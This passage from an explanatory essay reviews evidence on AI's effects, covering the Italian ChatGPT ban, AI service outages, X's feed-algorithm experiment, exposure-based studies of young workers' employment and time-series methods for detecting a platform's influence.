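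Many Italians also got around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose far above the level in a synthetic control built from other EU countries, then subsided over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, rose by roughly a tenth that week. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that people published fewer releases because they were spending time trying to regain access. If so, the fall reflected the disruption caused by the ban more than the value of ChatGPT.

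### Why the later study disagrees

Bonabi and colleagues made weekly counts of new projects, saved code changes and requests to merge code. They matched Italian users with similar users in France and Portugal and found the 6.4% fall during the ban. They argue that the earlier study missed it by looking at only four days. But the largest fall in their own weekly estimates, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, so a short window should have been enough to detect it. The length of the window also doesn't easily explain why newcomers did better in one study and much worse in the other.

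In the weekly estimates, Italian output relative to the comparison countries was already about 5% lower in the last four weeks before the ban than in the previous four, though no single week's difference was statistically significant. Measured against only those last four weeks, the fall during the ban would be about 4%. The best evidence that the ban caused some of this fall is that output recovered when ChatGPT came back, which a steady decline would not explain.

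The result for what Bonabi and colleagues call knowledge sharing (reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions) is harder to accept. This activity did not change significantly during the ban, then rose to 9.6% above its earlier level after the ban ended. They present this as an effect of access to ChatGPT, but Italians had the same access before the ban, so restoring it doesn't obviously explain a rise above the old level.

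The two teams also disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European launch to May 2024 and Bard's to July 2023. Both teams agree that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool for completing code. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues consider these figures similar and conclude that few people switched to Copilot. But switching would also make output fall less in the supported languages, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that it did.

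Their check for VPNs is even weaker. They repeated the analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming few people would have found a way around it by then, but searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many users kept their access, the true effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than 6.4%.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an early working paper, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so a difference that large may reflect fear of a long ban more than a few weeks of lost work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that during the ban forecasts were less accurate and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares was wider.

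### Outages

An outage gives people less time than a ban to find a workaround, and outages are much more common. Wu assembled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026, then compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some traders there run bots that profit from small price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new bot and when existing bots trade.

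The number of traders releasing new bots was about a third below normal on the day of an eight-hour disruption and again two days later, then rebounded the day after that. Bots that were already running traded as usual. The traders therefore seem to rely on AI to write their bots but not to run them. The rebound suggests that outages only delayed some releases, so the fall on the first day overstates what the traders lost.

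Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to study investors. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), trading fell significantly during outages, especially in the shares of companies that had just been in the news. This is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT at the time. But an outage of a few hours can't show whether years of using ChatGPT have changed how investors think about a company, because those habits would persist during the outage.

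### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared gaining an AI system with losing one in a single experiment. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid American users to keep to one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second.

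The table gives the effects in percentage points, with asterisks for those significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
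| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7* | +0.2 |

Switching off did not simply undo switching on, since the last column does not contain the same numbers with minus signs. A shortage of data does not explain this, because the switch-off group was three times as large. The 95% range for the first row, calculated from the published p-value, is about −1.2 to +3.1, which excludes a reversal of 4.7 points. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

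The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts from news organisations. People who switched to it started following conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists' posts would still appear after the algorithm was turned off. The researchers checked this by recording participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had been moved to the algorithm than for those who had not.

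People in the switch-off group hardly changed which accounts they followed. Many had presumably spent years adding accounts that the algorithm suggested, and they kept reading them.

People were not randomly assigned to the feeds they used before the study. Those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news, and they had deliberately avoided the default. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would be to switch the algorithm on for randomly chosen people, switch it off again for half of them and see whether their opinions returned to what they were before.

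### What the Facebook experiment could not show

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The algorithm may still have had political influence.

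That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which only switched the algorithm off. The result is what one would expect if Facebook's algorithm had never influenced anyone's politics. It is also what one would expect if the algorithm had influenced people for years, partly by leading them to pages and groups that they kept after the switch. The X experiment makes the second possibility much more plausible because it found both an effect of switching on and no effect of switching off. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened on Facebook, which had a different owner, different users and a different algorithm. (Researchers also dispute whether temporary changes that Facebook made to its algorithm during the experiment affected the result.)

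Studies in which people gave up Facebook fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving the platform reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm that recommended them.

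### Two weeks without an assistant

The 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues also found an effect of withdrawal, as two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. A likely reason is that much of ChatGPT's influence on people's social lives stops when they stop using it. Someone who can't ask a chatbot for a recipe may phone a relative that same evening. By contrast, someone who switches off X's algorithmic feed still follows the accounts it led them to.

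The daily reports support this account. The gap in social interactions between the two-week and one-day groups grew as the experiment went on. The two-week group did not spend significantly less time working. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference. This might mean that ChatGPT's effect builds up over months, although early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

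Zhao and colleagues found only narrow benefits, with no significant change in participants' emotional state or broader well-being. The loneliness result is also fairly fragile, with a p-value of 0.03 and uneven dropout. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a much smaller bonus. If less lonely people were the ones who left the one-day group, the comparison would exaggerate the effect. A correction for dropout gave a similar estimate, but it accounts only for differences the researchers recorded. On the other hand, about a fifth of the two-week finishers broke the rules and used an AI, which would make the estimated effect too small.

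Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the break ended, loneliness still differed by 0.16 standard deviations between those who had taken the longer break and the others. Giving the AI back therefore didn't undo the effect of taking it away, at least within two weeks. The people who had taken the longer break may have kept up friendships or habits from it. They also reported using AI less than the others, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. The experiment may misjudge ChatGPT's accumulated effect, because a two-week break may be too short to undo all of it, and some of the improvement may come from the experience of taking a break.

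### When finding no change is informative

Sometimes researchers want to know the effect of losing access itself. When Wu saw that existing bots kept trading during outages, it was reasonable to infer that they didn't need a working AI service for each trade, because bots that did would have stopped almost at once. The X experiment is useful to a regulator considering whether to require chronological feeds, because it suggests that such a rule would do little within seven weeks to reverse opinions the algorithm had already shifted.

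Finding no change after the AI is removed is much weaker evidence that it never had an effect. People must have actually lost access to the AI, which many Italians had not, and the estimate must be precise. In their second study, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in overall output, but their margin of error ranges from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

The effect must also be one that would have faded by the time the researchers measured it. Suppose a chatbot has raised someone's support for a policy by 10 points, and half of the remaining effect fades every six months once the chatbot is taken away. After two weeks, about 9.5 points would remain, so even a perfectly precise study would find a change of only half a point. If half of the remaining effect faded every three days instead, nearly all of it would be gone after two weeks, and a precise null result would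 be good evidence that the chatbot had little effect in the first place.

Researchers seldom know how fast an AI's effect fades. When removing the AI changes nothing, they can't tell whether its effect persisted or never existed. To distinguish the two, they also need to study people who don't yet have the AI. Gauthier and colleagues could do this because about a quarter of their participants were not using X's algorithm when the study began.

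## What can be inferred when almost everyone is exposed at once?

By 2026 it was hard to find American workers who could not have been affected by language models, since even people who never open a chatbot have colleagues, customers and competitors who do. But the models can do much more of an accountant's work than of a roofer's. Researchers therefore rank occupations by exposure and check whether employment in the more exposed ones has grown more slowly since ChatGPT came out. This is difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure instead of treated and untreated groups. It still assumes that, without the models, employment would have followed parallel trends in occupations as different as accounting and roofing.

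### How to score a job

Most of these studies use exposure scores from work that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The scores are based on O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 rated each task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, ½ if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings, so an occupation with four tasks rated 1, four rated ½ and two rated 0 scores (4 + 2 + 0)/10, or 0.6. Researchers then usually sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

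These ratings are GPT-4's estimates of what a model could do, and people may not use it that way. The Anthropic Economic Index, published by the company that makes Claude, instead counts how often people ask Claude for help with each occupation's tasks. It also separates requests that substitute for a person's work from requests that complement it. But it covers only one company's users, and its counts change as people find new uses. A score fixed in advance doesn't change in this way. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) builds one for each college major from the jobs its recent graduates held before language models spread.

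The choice of score can matter a great deal. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tried several on the payroll records of millions of American workers. With five alternatives to the Eloundou score, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022, while it had grown in the least exposed groups. Employment also fell in the occupations where people mostly use Claude to substitute for work. But when the researchers ranked occupations by complementary use, the top fifth had some of the fastest growth. Someone who took complementary use as the definition of exposure could have concluded that AI was creating jobs for the young. (With more recent data on how people use Claude, the pattern for complementary use is mixed.)

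But the score isn't always the reason studies disagree. Economic Innovation Group's *All Quiet on the AI Front* describes an analysis that used five scores from four papers and found no clear signs of disruption.

### Why the gap is not the total

Suppose that 1,000 workers have exposed jobs and 1,000 have other jobs, and that without AI both numbers would have stayed the same. AI leads employers to cut exposed jobs by 4%, to 960. Some of the hiring moves to the other jobs, which grow by 3%, to 1,030. The percentage changes in the two groups differ by 7 points, but total employment has fallen by only 0.5%, from 2,000 to 1,990.

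The gap counts some people twice, as it did with orders that one online seller won from another. Of the 40 workers missing from exposed jobs, 30 now work in the comparison group, and their move accounts for 3 of the gap's 7 points.

Many different totals are compatible with the same gap.

| Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on other jobs | Gap | Effect on total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | −3% | 7 points | −6.5% |
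| −7% | 0% | 7 points | −3.5% |
| −4% | +3% | 7 points | −0.5% |
| −1% | +6% | 7 points | +2.5% |

If s is the share of workers in exposed jobs, then

total effect = effect on other jobs − s × gap

Comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones estimates only the difference between AI's effects on the two groups. The subtraction removes the effect on the less exposed jobs, and collecting more data of the same kind does not recover it. Economists call this the missing intercept. To estimate the total effect, a researcher has to assume something about how AI affected the less exposed jobs, and assuming it had no effect on them is often the least believable option.

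### The 19% gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, and departures did not increase.

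Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The researchers conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses.

Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. At the start, 57 of every 100 worked in the two most exposed groups of jobs. Two different effects of AI could each produce the whole 19% gap. If AI removed exposed jobs that would otherwise have grown in number by 10%, it eliminated about 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. If it instead moved people from exposed jobs to others, about 5 in every 100 moved, without reducing total employment.

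The researchers also tested whether other features of exposed occupations could explain the divergence. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
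| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Excluding computer occupations barely changes the result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. But adjusting for education halves the estimate and leaves it on the edge of statistical significance. In the sample that starts in 2021, the estimate falls from 19.3 points to 5.9 and is no longer significant.

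It isn't obvious whether to adjust for education. If the pandemic damaged the education of people who then applied for graduate jobs, education is a confounder and the smaller figure is better. But AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The data can't narrow that range much because few occupations have similar education levels but different exposure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Even among occupations with few graduates, exposed jobs declined relative to others, which suggests that worse schooling is not the whole explanation.

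The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, probably because office work survived the lockdowns better than restaurant work did. That lead had disappeared by November 2022, and by mid-2026 the most exposed jobs had fallen 17 points behind. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* said that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models spread, even during the pandemic. The revision, which matches jobs to exposure scores more carefully, no longer supports that claim.

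They argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped at the old level. That is reasonable, but there is little sign that the decline changed pace when ChatGPT arrived. A fall of 13 points in nearly two and a half years and one of 17 points in just over three and a half both average roughly 5 points a year. AI is therefore a more plausible reason for the decline continuing than for it beginning.

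Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI. Newspaper readers could easily have missed this because the paper's title compares young workers to canaries in a coal mine.

### The dispute over interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, attributes the fall in advertisements for the most exposed jobs to the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022. Those advertisements peaked in March and April of that year, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The economists consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing, and those industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

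They also doubt that employers could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. In the two occupations that the payroll study used as its main examples, software engineering and customer service, almost half of the fall in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT into their own software in March of that year, and it didn't release a version with corporate security guarantees until August. In a government survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

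A hiring freeze with any cause would look like a problem for the young alone. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and all hiring stops for a year with no layoffs, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because they gain as many people at one end as they lose at the other. This weakens the argument that, because experienced workers in the same occupations were spared, the cause must have been aimed at beginners. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel.

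The payroll researchers replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used estimates of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Among both high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity occupations, young workers' employment fell more than average in the most AI-exposed jobs.

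Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 study for the opposite conclusion, because it found that interest-rate changes affected workers with easily automated tasks more. The tasks that looked easy to automate before 2020 may have been different from those that language models do well. The sensitivity estimates also aren't specific to young workers, come from rate changes before 2020, and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies.

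When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline for exposed young workers became noticeable only in 2024. They accepted that earlier declines were probably due at least in part to other causes. The 19% gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes that earlier period. The August revision makes even the 2024 date less certain, because the estimates with firm-level controls changed considerably when the researchers improved their data processing.

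Interest rates alone do not easily explain the last two years, because they stabilised and then fell while the gap kept growing. The group aged 22 to 25 also turns over completely every four years, so the effect of a hiring freeze in 2022 should have faded from the figures by mid-2026 unless something else kept hiring low. Possible causes include AI, remote work and disrupted schooling.

Government records partly support both sides. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring and employment of early-career workers fell in industries more exposed to AI, across most sectors of the economy. Hiring began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing fits an effect of AI, but the Google economists find such a fast reaction implausible. Tucker also reports some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

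### Graduates looking for work

If employers have stopped hiring beginners, more graduates might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and focused on June to August, when this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

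Unemployment among young graduates was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. Including them raised the young graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

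The main weakness is the baseline. The researchers compared 2026 with the previous four years because they thought AI might only now be common enough at work to have a detectable effect. But only one of those four summers came before ChatGPT. Suppose AI had added half a point to graduate unemployment each year from 2023. By the summer of 2026 the effect would be 2 points, but the average of the four earlier summers would already include an effect of 0.75 points, so the comparison would show only 1.25. The design is therefore better suited to finding a sudden jump in 2026 than a slow rise.

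### Danish workplaces

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses survey data on who was using AI, which exposure scores can only estimate. The survey covered Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Its late-2024 round had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and the researchers compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users.

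Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out anything above 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) gave a limit of 1% in an earlier version that people still quote. Even daily users and people who reported large productivity gains earned no more than they otherwise would have. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

The researchers found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been steeper in the first group, but it wasn't. Chen and Stratton's study of software firms also found no significant effect of adoption on employment.

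This is the best evidence against the simple story in which a firm buys an AI and stops hiring juniors, but it is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect on junior jobs. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers combined encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 28% used one daily. If effects depend on daily use, this 21-point difference means that comparing the two kinds of workplace would show only about a fifth of the effect of moving everyone from no use to daily use.

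A comparison of workplaces within an occupation would not show an effect that reaches all of them. If small businesses start asking ChatGPT about tax and stop paying accountants, every accountancy firm loses customers, whether or not its own staff use chatbots. Comparing accountancy firms with each other would not reveal that loss, just as comparing occupations does not reveal any effect they share.

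### One and a half million missing jobs

A projected trend avoids this problem because it doesn't need a comparison group. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the labour market. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if they had kept growing along their 2005–2019 path.

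The shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is a total rather than a gap between groups, but it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The shortfall also depends on the assumed trend, and would vanish if the assumed annual growth in white-collar employment after 2019 were about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. Actual employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that were projected to be added above the April 2023 level.

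### How far the studies really disagree

| Study | Data | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Employment at ages 22–25 | Same ages in less exposed jobs | 19% lower |
| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey to August 2026 | Unemployment of recent graduates | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise |
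| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and records to December 2024 | Earnings, hours and employment | Non-adopters in the same occupations | Close to zero |
| Burning Glass, in Irwin and Brown | US employment in 2026 | Number of white-collar jobs | Growth path of 2005–2019 | 1.5 million fewer |

The first two results can both be true. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now manages a shop lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. Someone who reacts to a bad job market by starting a master's degree drops out of Fairlie and Wu's figures, which exclude students. Including students can also mislead, since more young people may be choosing to study for other reasons. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* therefore recommends looking at employment rates both with and without students.

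Job advertisements and employment can even move in opposite directions. In early 2020, advertisements fell more for exposed jobs than for others, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet, yet the payroll data show young workers' employment in exposed jobs rising relative to other jobs. A fall in advertisements in 2022 therefore does not reliably indicate what happened to employment.

Differences in data account for much of the disagreement about size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison for 2022 to 2024 using the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap that could be chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 points in the payroll data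 and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed jobs did 7.4 points worse in the payroll data and 24.5 points better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains part of the discrepancy, but counting respondents without the weights raises the overall survey gap to only 4.7 points. The payroll sample also leans toward large, surviving firms, so any young programmers who moved to start-ups would appear in it as lost employment.

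The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about young people in office-based industries at established companies than about young Americans in general.

The disagreement with the Danish study is mainly about whether AI can cause a decline that adopting and non-adopting workplaces share. The difference between countries matters less, because both studies found the same pattern when they compared occupations. The periods they cover also overlap only partly. If the American decline did become noticeable in 2024 once firm-level changes are removed, the Danish records cover only its first year, before most companies had AI agents.

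Splitting the American payroll data in the Danish way would help, but ADP removes the firms' identities, so the researchers can't match firms to records of AI use and could compare only states. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and it fell least in the states that use Claude least. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the heavy-use states probably also have more technology and finance companies, which the Google economists think higher interest rates hurt most.

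## Can influence be found with no start date and no comparison group?

Studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI depend on some jobs being less affected than others, and most use November 2022 as the start date. A recommendation algorithm that has run for years, changes constantly and reaches everyone on its platform gives researchers neither a comparison group nor a start date. They may still have a long daily record of what the system did and what people did, and several methods try to find influence in such a record.

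### Does one series help predict another?

The economist Clive Granger published the best-known of these methods in 1969. Let x_t be the system's behaviour on day t and y_t the public's. The researcher predicts y from its own past, adds the past of x, and checks whether the prediction improves:

y_t = a + b₁·y_{t−1} + … + b_p·y_{t−p} + c₁·x_{t−1} + … + c_p·x_{t−p} + e_t

Here p is the number of past days in the regression and e_t is the remaining error. If a test rejects the hypothesis that every c is zero, economists say that x "Granger-causes" y. The term is too strong, because the test shows only that the public's future can be predicted better from the system's past and the public's past together than from the public's past alone, which can happen without any influence.

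In an invented example, a chatbot with web access affects nobody's decision to buy flood insurance. It mentions flood insurance more often the day after a flood makes the news. People buy the insurance two days after the flood, because they first spend a day comparing prices.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in the news (not recorded) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
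| Chatbot mentions per 1,000 answers | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Policies sold | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 150 |

News of floods is a hidden common cause of the chatbot's mentions and the insurers' sales, and it reaches the chatbot a day before it reaches the insurers. Yesterday's mentions therefore predict today's sales perfectly (sales = 75 + 12.5 × mentions), and each extra mention per 1,000 answers seems to cause 12.5 more policy sales. If floods come at random, past sales don't help to predict mentions, so the influence seems to run only from mentions to sales.

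If the researcher had recorded the news, neither the news nor the chatbot's mentions would have improved predictions made from the other, because this chatbot follows the news exactly. To separate the two, the researcher would need days on which the chatbot departed from the news.

Newer methods drop the straight lines but keep this difficulty. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much the past of x reduces uncertainty about y:

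TE(x → y) = H(y_t | past of y) − H(y_t | past of y and past of x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If floods make the news on a random half of days, tomorrow's sales are as uncertain as a coin toss until the researcher looks at today's mentions, which predict them exactly. The transfer entropy is therefore one bit, the highest possible here, although the mentions have no effect on sales.

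Convergent cross mapping, which George Sugihara and colleagues proposed in 2012, tests for causation by estimating the cause from the effect. If sea temperature drives a fish population, the population's history carries traces of the temperature, so a researcher can use the fish record to estimate past temperatures. If the estimates improve as the record gets longer, that is evidence that temperature affects the fish. The method suits systems that follow fairly regular rules with little random noise, and public opinion does not fit that description well. The method can also falsely indicate that one series drives the other when a strong outside force drives both.

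PCMCI, a method by Jakob Runge and colleagues, takes many time series and draws a graph of which ones influence which. For each series, it first discards the past values that stop being useful predictors once it accounts for the others. It then tests each remaining link while holding constant the likely causes of both ends. This can remove a false link created by a common cause if that cause is in the data, but the standard version assumes that no common cause is missing. Later versions allow for hidden causes, but they often can't determine what explains a link.

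All these methods can miss real influence too. If a chatbot slants every answer by the same amount every day, x never varies, so it can't help predict anything.

### How far a platform could move people

The chatbot in the example reacted to the news. A recommender reacts to the same people it may be influencing, so its behaviour and theirs are each a cause of the other. This is the feedback behind performativity, and Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of its strength. A firm's performative power is

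P = the largest value, over all f in F, of (1/n) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and the sum runs over its n users. For user u, z(u) is the data under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is the data if the firm made change f, and dist is the distance between them, such as the difference in daily viewing time. Suppose one change would make half the users watch ten minutes more a day and the other half ten minutes less. The average effect is zero, but the firm's power is at least ten minutes, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

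It is "at least" ten because some other change might move people further. Any single measured effect therefore gives a lower bound, provided users don't affect each other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with Google and a price-comparison website. Experiments had found that consistently moving the top search result down can reduce its clicks by up to 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume figures for how much of the site's traffic comes from Google's top two results, and calculate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's visits.

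This measures what a firm could do, and a firm with a great deal of power may never use it. It also covers only one firm at a time. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, competition leaves two firms that offer interchangeable services with no power. But if two rival chatbots slanted their answers in the same direction, their joint effect could be large even though neither company could influence people much by changing its own product.

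### Learning from repeated interaction

Estimating the effect of a platform's recommendations is harder. If the platform uses a fixed rule to calculate them from past viewing, people with identical histories get identical recommendations, so nobody can show what a different recommendation would have done. The same problem arose with the chatbot that followed the news exactly.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, found a way round it that uses the order of events. Their model has two equations:

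x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

Here x_t is what a person watches in week t, u_t is what the platform then recommends, and ξ_t is an outside shock, such as an illness or a new trend. The function f describes how people respond to their own past viewing, and g, which the researcher wants to find, describes how they respond to recommendations. The functions h and r describe the platform's rule.

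Suppose people watch half as many hours of a topic as they did the week before, plus 0.2 hours for each recommendation. The platform recommends one video for each hour watched in the latest week, plus half as many videos as it recommended the week before. Ana and Ben start with no recommendations.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of cooking videos, week 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Hours of cooking videos, week 2 | 4 | 4 |
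| Recommendations after week 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Hours of cooking videos, week 3 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

After week 2, Ana gets more recommendations than Ben because the platform still gives some weight to week 1. In this model, week 1 has no other way of affecting week 3 once the researcher has matched people on week 2. The difference of 0.6 hours must therefore come from the three additional recommendations, which gives the correct effect of 0.2 hours each. (Real data would also contain shocks in week 3, so the researcher would average over many such pairs.)

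The comparison needs shocks in two consecutive weeks. A shock in week 1 makes Ana and Ben different, and another in week 2 happens to bring them back to the same number of hours. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two such shocks are enough and one generally isn't. If all the relationships are linear, a longer record can replace one of the shocks.

| Assumption | How a real platform could break it |
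|---|---|
| Shocks are independent from week to week | An election holds the same people's interest for months |
| Viewing depends only on the previous week's viewing and recommendations | Old habits keep affecting what people watch |
| The equations stay the same, and the effects of viewing and recommendations add up | Engineers change the algorithm, or recommendations work better on people who already like the topic |
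| Recommendations respond sufficiently to changes in viewing | The platform limits a topic or shows everyone the same thing |
| The researcher has data on every common cause | The platform also uses location, friends' activity or advertising contracts |

The first two assumptions seem the least safe. If Ana watched so much in week 1 because she had taken up cooking, she would probably watch more than Ben in week 3 whatever the platform recommended, and a researcher using the method would attribute her extra viewing to the recommendations. The third assumption fails on a platform like X if Musk is right that updates come every day or two. Applying the model to a chatbot would be harder still, since a researcher would have to reduce its answers to a few numbers to write down u_t.

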